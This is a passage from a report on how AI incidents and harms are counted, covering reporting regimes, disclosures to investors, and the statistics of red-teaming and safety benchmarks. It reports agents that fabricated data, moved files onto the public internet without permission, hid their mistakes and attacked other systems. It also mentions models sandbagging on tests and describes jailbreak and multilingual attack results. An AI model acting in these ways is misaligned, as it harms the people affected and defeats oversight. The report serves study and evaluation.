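A defender of the frontier rules could reply that a regulator can read every report from a handful of companies, while requiring reports from every business that uses an AI agent might make the important cases hard to find among trivial ones. Other industries have handled this by setting up several reporting channels. Wei and Heim describe at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the US aviation regulator, each for a different group such as pilots, flight attendants or technicians. Reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and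 laboratories, among others. A similar system would give AI regulators much more complete information than reports from developers alone, though they would have to remove many more duplicates.

### Compulsory crash reports

The longest-running compulsory reporting scheme for AI covers cars. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

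NHTSA's first release of data on driver assistance, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla reported 273 of them. Tesla's cars send it data over a mobile connection, which helps the company learn of crashes that other makers may miss.

Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first learns of 95 through its cars' telemetry, and the second learns of 20 through complaints and lawsuits. Both obey the order fully, yet the first appears almost five times as dangerous. NHTSA advises against comparing makers' totals for this reason, and because the totals aren't adjusted for how many cars each maker has on the road or how far people drive them. Adjusting for mileage would not solve the telemetry problem, because if both makers' cars had driven the same distance, the first maker's reported crash rate would still be almost five times the second's.

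Robotaxi operators own their fleets and monitor them closely, so they probably miss very few crashes. Comparing robotaxis with driver assistance therefore has the same flaw as comparing the two makers.

A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The crash was counted from the start, but anyone who relied on Cruise's description would have misjudged what went wrong.

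### New demands in autumn 2026

OpenAI adopted a policy on disclosing misaligned behaviour after outsiders exposed a case that it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, and promised a reporting framework.

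OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes.

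The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to publish and could change its criteria. Still, it may reveal incidents that no outsider could, such as an agent fabricating data inside the company. By contrast, researchers could find the wiki posts because they were on someone else's website, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could tell OpenAI that OpenAI's agents had attacked it because the attack hit its own systems.

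The US government began asking for reports too. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to the visa applications. The task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. They gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

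The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they hurt nobody and would fall well short of California's definition of a catastrophe.

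The federal definition also excludes some harmful events. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent follows them and empties a customer's account, the customer is harmed far more than the State Department was. But this is not primarily a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. Whether an incident qualifies depends mainly on how bad its consequences were under California's law and on what caused it under the federal guidance, so the combined number of reports would measure neither harm nor loss of control.

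The agencies also ask companies to share near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Near misses could reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but they will inflate the totals unless readers count them separately.

### What investors are told

Companies listed on US stock markets have an older duty to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two studies matched known AI incidents to these companies' filings. Their headline figures seem to conflict because the studies addressed different questions.

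In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked whether investors could find a particular incident in the filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the filings mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation, although a second reader classified all three differently. For another 278, the filings discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, but only 84 of those passages matched both. The filings contained nothing related to the remaining 22.

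The incidents that appeared had mostly cost the company a lot of money or put it in legal trouble. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges after closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

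The search could have missed some oblique references. To check, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had not found, and none was mentioned. That result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, the search would have missed disclosures of about 21 of the 300 incidents without a specific or legal disclosure, and more than nine in ten would still be undisclosed.

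The study had too few cases to show whether severe incidents are more likely to be disclosed. Filings covered two of the 42 severe incidents, counting legal consequences, and four of the 215 least severe ones. The study could have reliably detected a difference only if severe incidents had been disclosed at about seven times the rate of the least severe ones.

The November 2026 paper *Whose Risks Count?* sorted incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk to check whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. It compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies had disclosed before and afterwards. For example, Alphabet had already warned about the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

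Half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share varied enormously by harm, and for some harms it has fallen steeply:

| Kind of harm | Type never disclosed, earlier incidents | Type never disclosed, recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fail, make errors or suffer attacks | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
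| Discrimination or toxic content that affects groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Differences in how much companies disclose do not fully explain the bottom row. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of these social harms, compared with 29% when the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. The most likely explanation is money, since a company can lose a lawsuit over a crash, but nobody can easily sue it for leaving the public worse informed.

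Much of the fall in the middle row may come from standard wording rather than real improvement. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and one such sentence can cover dozens of later incidents. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. *Whose Risks Count?* cites earlier research which found that companies' warnings used to be associated with later breaches, and that the association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn of such risks regardless of their exposure.

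The two studies found similar rates of company disclosure for particular incidents. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, against 1.3% in the smaller study. Neither result shows that anyone broke the law, because an incident can be serious for its victims but trivial for a company with Alphabet's revenue. Both studies started from incidents that the public already knew about. Filings also don't cover companies without US-listed shares. OpenAI wasn't listed, yet it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

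### Whether reporting duties discourage looking

A company that has to report what it knows can report less by collecting less information. The carmaker above with 95 reported crashes could bring its total closer to its rival's by switching off the telemetry. Amazon drew attention by scanning its training data, which gives other companies a similar reason not to scan theirs. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose making reporting cheaper and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

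A candid report can also be used against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because fear of a fine deters people from volunteering information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

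The task force seems to have moved towards this view. In mid-November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that volunteer reports of critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. If the article is right, the protection is incomplete, because advice to federal agencies doesn't stop customers from suing or bind the states.

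The threat of punishment may also be worth keeping, because without it a company could report a failure, receive protection and carry on much as before. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study of US mines in which injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, which suggests that disclosure can change how companies behave as well as what they report. But mines are inspected, and a mining company can't easily avoid learning that a worker has broken a leg. An AI company can much more easily remain unaware of harm.

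Companies would benefit less from not knowing about incidents if they had a duty to look for them. The EU Act requires companies to monitor their high-risk systems after release, though Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. In the United States, the Justice Department issued guidance on corporate use of AI on 3 December 2026. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that it refers companies to an earlier White House accord, under which they should have rigorous controls to detect problems quickly and fix them. A company that had chosen not to monitor its agents might then find it hard to plead ignorance.

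No study has measured how these incentives affect the reporting of AI incidents. The 12-month protection may raise the number of reports, and the number may fall when the protection ends, even if systems fail just as often.

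## Red-team findings and safety tests

A company can look for harm before its customers encounter it by red-teaming a system or running a safety benchmark, which gives the system a fixed list of prompts and counts the bad answers. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors or other AI models. Both methods show what someone can make a system do, but they don't measure how often it does harm in use.

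Testers usually choose prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that the results may therefore be a poor guide to a model's behaviour after release. The paper reports that running the new model in contexts taken from real use generally predicted later behaviour better than the usual tests did. It still recommends those tests for rare, severe failures, which a realistic sample would seldom contain.

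How often people make a request matters as well as how often the model mishandles it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a public collection of real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. In the chats, requests about sexual content were about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm. The formula gives one unrefused self-harm request in about 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in about 110. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. These numbers are rough, because ordinary requests are often milder than test prompts and answering a request doesn't always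 cause harm.

### When two success rates can be compared

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests they got the system to comply with. Researchers use these rates to rank systems or attack methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

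One study they examined credited a new attack method with a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request and needed only the best of them to succeed, while the older method got one answer. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of independent attempts. If p is 1%, a tester with 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The same system can therefore look almost perfectly safe or almost defenceless, depending on how many attempts the tester allows. The 98% figure may be useful to a bank worried about persistent criminals, but it would be a very misleading estimate of what happens to ordinary customers.

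Even when the number of attempts is equal, a red-team test is only informative if its requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly fine in two. The original study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but those rates are weak evidence of whether the models were dangerous.

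The judge that decides whether each attack succeeded is usually another AI model, and it also makes mistakes. Its errors distort the reported success rate, just as a classifier's errors distort a count from company logs.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally vulnerable systems get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
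|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

An older version of Claude had a safe way of responding that automatic judges often mistook for compliance, but they rarely made this mistake with other models.

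A fair comparison would use the same requests, number of attempts and definition of success for both systems, and would check the judge's errors on each separately. A company testing a model before and after a fix can come close. The company would then know whether the model had become harder to misuse in the ways it tested, but not how many people the fix had protected.

### What a clean result is worth

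Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much reassurance a company should take from a test that finds nothing. Suppose the model's harm rate is either at an elevated level, p₁, or at an acceptable level, p₀. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a model with the elevated rate would pass all n prompts, divided by the chance that a model with the acceptable rate would. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't favor either rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

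AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the elevated failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the elevated rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should then put the chance of the elevated rate at 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the elevated rate falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that benchmarks are worthless, since they can provide good evidence about common failures, though very little about rare ones.

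The table shows how quickly the evidence runs out. False reassurance here means that a model with the stated harm rate passes every prompt.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Prompts needed to keep false reassurance under 5% | Harms in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
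| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 10,000 |

If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 520 typical conversations will almost certainly miss it. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues considered, would still cause it 1,000 times a day. If none of the 520 conversations shows the harm, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in 174. A rate just below that limit would mean more than 5 million harms in a billion conversations.

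The last column assumes that the model fails as often in use as it does on the test. Testers can do much better than the column suggests if they know which subjects are likely to cause failures. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about overdoses, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1% of those. Only one conversation in 100,000 would be harmful, but 520 prompts about overdoses would have a 99.5% chance of exposing the problem. This is a good reason to choose difficult prompts. But if nobody thought to test overdoses, a million prompts on other subjects without a failure would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice about them.

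Kaur makes the same point formally: a test that finds no harm sets no upper bound on harm in use unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and real ones. Kaur also compared two leading benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still closely resemble real attackers' requests. Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests.

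Many benchmark prompts are also variations on one another, so a test provides less information than its number of prompts suggests. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a list of prompts. If a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, its failure to break a model cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. To estimate these chances, a company has to test the team on a reference model known to have the flaw. Kaur finds that companies often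 build such models but almost never report the results.

Models may also do worse in tests than elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this "sandbagging" in experiments. Sandbagging would make a failure to find a dangerous ability less reassuring than the formula implies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution to the problem of small samples. They estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That is a large gain, but going from 520 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating to nearly two million times as many.

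### Harms outside the threat model

A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people considered in a threat model and the people who end up using the system. Medicine has had similar gaps. For example, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people. Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal, a difference that testing more light-skinned people would not have revealed.

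Gaikwad looked for such a gap in AI by putting 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. Software translated the requests from English into five other languages, and another AI model labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with added context | Total out of 75 |
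|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five translations together produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), compared with none in English, so a company that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

The individual figures are weak. The 24% rate for Yoruba requests with added context comes from six answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 43%, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. Gaikwad reports that a gap this large would occur about once in 770 tries if the rates were equal, but that calculation treats the 375 translated requests as independent, when they are translations of the same 75 requests. Comparing one language at a time with English is safer. Seven requests failed in Hindi but not in English, and none failed only in English.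 If language made no difference, the chance that all seven would fail only in Hindi is 1 in 128.

So chance probably doesn't explain the result, but the labelling might. If the labelling model wrongly flags more harmless answers in Yoruba than in English, it could create a gap where none exists, as with the two systems in the table of judge errors. Gaikwad regards the rates as a lower bound, because machine translation loses slang and local references that can carry an attack. Translation may lower the measured rates in this way, but unchecked labels could raise them. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it is best read as a reason to run a larger one with native speakers.

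Gaikwad cites an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. The conversations differed in length as well as language, so language may account for only part of the difference.

One objection is that companies fix these gaps after release, once users report failures. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In a 2023 study, attacks on GPT-4 in other languages succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 9.3% here. The drop is consistent with such fixes but doesn't measure their effect, because the two studies used different models and methods.

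Gaikwad replies that a company can fix only the problems that reach it. Incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so a failure in Yoruba may never reach the company, and faster fixes would mainly help people whose problems already get noticed. This argument is convincing for companies that wait for reports. A company with its own logs could search conversations itself, but only in languages where its classifier works. The developer of a downloadable model like Llama can't search conversations on copies that people run themselves.

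### Who chooses the harms

People decide which harms a test includes. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields.

Ten of them had reused existing collections, often along with their categories of harm, so a harm missing from an early list can be missing from many later tests. Those who made their own choices relied on personal judgement. One filled a dataset mainly with requests for illegal suggestions, considering these more severe than fake news about celebrities. Another, testing for prejudice, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

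These preferences favour harms that a law or company policy already names and that appear in a single answer. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 studied single exchanges. Such tests can catch instructions for a crime but not a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Most of the interviewees were academics, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so red teams at large AI companies may work differently. There is less evidence on company staff, and it is not encouraging. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research finding that most employees who do this work have limited expertise in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes in-house red-teamers who must handle conflicting ideas of harm without enough guidance or user research.

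Benchmarks also tend to cover familiar harms. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, so in the rest a mildly offensive answer can count as much as one that could lead to someone's death.

Inviting the public to test a system can widen the range of harms found. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests that people without expertise in attacks can reveal everyday failures, or failures in other cultures and languages, that experts may not anticipate. But volunteers who enjoy trying to break a chatbot are not a random sample of its users.

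### Tests and recorded harm

Experts' priorities can differ greatly from the record of what has gone wrong. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranking of the top ten risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead that project, compared a ranking based on the votes of about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 incident records. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.20 as measured by kappa (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57).

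The experts ranked prompt injection (text an attacker slips in that a model treats as instructions) first and misinformation thirteenth. In the incident records, prompt injection came twelfth and misinformation second. The difference doesn't prove the experts wrong, since companies' defenses may be keeping prompt injection rare in the records, and the experts' attention would then be part of the reason for the low count. The records are also skewed, because 6,297 of them come from databases of security flaws, which can list a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone. Misinformation's high rank depends heavily on the other 342, which come from a database of news stories and were sorted by software whose accuracy on them nobody checked by hand.

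*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives a different reason to doubt that tests cover most harm. It assigned each of its 1,331 incidents involving children to the failure most directly implicated:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
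| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An image-recognition test might have shown that the detector makes such errors, but not that the school would call armed police before a person had checked the picture.

Testing might have prevented more than 15% of the incidents. Despite its title, the study ran no benchmarks, so it doesn't show which systems would have passed one. The coders also recorded only one failure per incident. When students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, the coders classified the case as malicious use, but a tester could easily have discovered that the app would produce such images. The coders' agreement on failures was 0.67, just enough for tentative conclusions.

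Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse pattern in *RealHarm*, a dataset of chatbot failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 that had a credible record of the conversation. They attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. The two studies' results differ mainly because *RealHarm* contains only text conversations, while the incidents involving children also include cameras, image generators and recommendation systems.

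In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues classed 33% of the problems as misinformation or fabrication, and 10% as cases in which a user had disrupted the system's operation, for example by prompt injection. A red team that spends its time imitating attackers could easily miss errors that occur in ordinary use, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy for a customer.

Le Jeune and colleagues also ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, which are meant to block harmful exchanges. Three commercial filters caught between 10% and 50% of the 68 conversations. General-purpose language models caught 75% to 90%, but they had been given descriptions of the dataset's own categories of harm, so some of the gap probably reflects what each system was designed or instructed to detect. For example, a filter built to detect hate and violence is unlikely to flag a false statement about airline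 fares.

The dataset includes only failures that could hurt the organisation running the chatbot, so these percentages are not rates of harm to the public. Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases. Bad guidance to vulnerable people makes up 5% of the problems, perhaps because such conversations seldom become public. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

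Tests also stop too early to measure many harms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Whether anyone could use that content, or could have found it with a search engine, remains unknown. They propose measuring uplift instead:

uplift = what people achieve with the AI ÷ what they achieve without it

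If novices complete 10% of a dangerous task using ordinary web searches and 12% with a chatbot's help, the uplift is 1.2, however alarming the chatbot's answers look. A red team that counted alarming answers would exaggerate the danger. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build real weapons, so they use safer tasks, and performance on these may not predict performance on dangerous ones.

Counting answers can also understate harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most tests judge isolated exchanges without considering who the user is. Advice on eating 1,200 calories a day might pass such a test and still be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

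### Finding a harm before anyone is hurt

Despite these limits, red-teaming can reveal a harm before it hurts anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism because a single example can prove that a failure is possible, without calculating a rate. Kaur adds that reproducing a harmful output settles whether the model can produce it, which no number of clean prompts could do.

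Testers can also find harms that victims would never notice, such as the bias in Mengesha and colleagues' postcode model. A tester with access to the model could submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores. A few hundred pairs might expose a bias that had not appeared in any complaint or news story.

A safety test could find the bias in the postcode model only if someone thought to check postcodes. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that lists of harms derived from regulation or theory may miss the ways systems fail in use, and proposes a child safety test that draws on both recorded incidents and expert advice. A test based only on past incidents would leave out the postcode bias, but someone who had worked in lending might well think to check for it.

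## The same harms counted through different sources

Researchers rarely count one AI harm through several sources at once. One exception is the harm from chatbots' replies to people who talk about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues concluded in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (April 2026) that this problem was "escalating", meaning that exposure and the harm rate were both rising. In the later version of the paper, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, exposure still rises but the harm rate falls by almost half, which they call "mitigating".

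The April version relied on the news databases. Matches in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) rose from 8 in 2024 to 55 in 2025, while the estimated number of Americans using chatbots for emotional support rose from 64 million to 88 million. The user estimates are weak because the researchers had no direct data on emotional support and instead used the shares of survey respondents who said they used ChatGPT to learn new things or for entertainment.

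The later version searched the databases again and removed AIM's duplicates and composite narratives. It also added estimates based on company figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) | 2 | 12 | 6-fold rise |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold rise |
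| Separate cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3-fold rise |
| Relevant US conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold rise |
| Relevant US conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
| Undesired replies per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% fall |

### What the databases can support

A database entry usually concerns someone whose story reached the press, while an undesired reply may not harm the user. Ignoring that difference, the AIID had one entry for every 1.2 million undesired replies in 2024 and one for every 330,000 in 2025. If the company-based estimates are right, the number of entries per undesired reply rose 3.6-fold in a year. Publicity could easily explain that rise. But the 2024 figure is based on two entries, and with a third the rise would have been 2.4-fold.

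Neither database supports a trend under the paper's own rule. The search software is set not to report a trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had two in 2024. AIM had eight, but only one separate case remained after cleaning.

Adding up the harm described in each entry distorts the count further. A language model estimated the lowest and highest number of cases behind each entry, and the software summed the estimates. The AIID's 12 entries for 2025 came to between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of those entries are composite narratives about a pattern among many users, and a guess of thousands for one of them exceeds all the individual cases combined. Judging by the last two digits of each total, the ordinary entries probably contributed about 14 cases to the low total and 25 to the high one.

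The researchers guard against vague estimates by abstaining when the upper limit is more than 100 times the lower one. Here the upper limit is only 11 times the lower one, so this rule doesn't exclude the inflated total.

### Where the falling harm rate comes from

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 looks like a finding about millions of conversations. But Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by an assumed share of undesired replies. Dividing by the number of conversations simply returns that share:

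harm rate = (conversations × undesired share) ÷ conversations = undesired share

The 4 million and 12 million cancel out, so any other numbers would have produced the same harm rates. The researchers based the shares on OpenAI's grading of its own models on challenging conversations. They assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8%, using 60% for 2024 and a mixture for 2025. The 20% and 8% are close to the failure rates of 23% and 9% that OpenAI published for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5.

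Those conversations were deliberately difficult, so the estimates are almost certainly too high for ordinary use. Even so, the trend could still be right. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often in both years, the estimates would drop to 240,000 and 400,000, and the harm rate would still fall by 45%. OpenAI also estimated that the rate in real traffic fell by 65% after the October update, close to the 61% fall on its test.

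The earlier step, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. Clinicians working with OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers from October's GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the 60% describes GPT-4o, a 52% reduction would bring it to 29%, not 8%, and the harm rate for 2025 would have fallen by less. The results also depend on the test. OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 87.4% on self-harm intent in an addendum to the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model. That is a failure rate of about 13%, compared with 23% in the other test of the same model.

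An outside test suggested the opposite. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reported that researchers gave both models the same 120 prompts and got 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. At these rates, the share of harmful replies would have risen from 43% towards 53%, and the 2025 total would be between 5.2 and 6.3 million instead of 4 million.

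This test is no better a guide to ordinary use. It took place before the October update and included prompts on eating disorders. The examples in Futurism suggest that many of its prompts asked for harmful material, such as a fictional suicide note, which is different from a user confiding in a chatbot. The gap is also small. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison might give stronger evidence.

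Finally, the estimate applies OpenAI's grades to every chatbot. The April version assumed ChatGPT had 80% of the market. If the other 20% of conversations had stayed at 60%, the overall rate for 2025 would be 0.38.

The number of undesired replies probably rose. If relevant conversations tripled, the undesired share would have had to drop by more than two-thirds for the number to fall. It is much less certain that a typical conversation became safer, because the evidence is mostly one company's evaluation of its own work.

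### Cars, scams, cyberattacks and arrests

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same method to four other harms. Each pair of numbers in the table compares an earlier period with a later one.

| Harm | AIID matches | Another count | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes | 4, then 4 | 537, then 1,021 crash reports to the US road-safety regulator | Miles driven, up 3.3-fold | Mitigating |
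| Deepfake investment scams | 13, then 21 | 48,000, then 73,000 FBI complaints about all investment fraud | Scam attempts, unknown | Unclassifiable |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | 1, then 2 | 117, then 50 data breaches | Attempted attacks, unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error | 6, then 6 | 2, then 2 documented by a civil liberties group | Share of jurisdictions using the technology, roughly estimated | Unclassifiable |

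The number of self-driving crashes in the AIID stayed level in years when compulsory reports of such crashes nearly doubled. Most of the crashes in those reports damaged property without injuring anyone, so the press had little reason to cover them.

The mileage estimates matter as much as the crash counts. In April the researchers put the miles driven at 78 million and then 156 million, which implied a 7% fall in crashes per mile. Their later mileage estimates implied a 42% fall. The researchers classed the harm as mitigating in both versions, and in the later one they gave that classification a 91% probability.

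For deepfake investment scams, the count for 2025 could be almost anything:

- The AIID had 21 matching entries.
- The FBI received about 4,400 complaints about investment fraud that mentioned AI.
- It received about 62,000 about "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media.
- If only about 5% of fraud victims complain, there were some 1.24 million victims of pig butchering.

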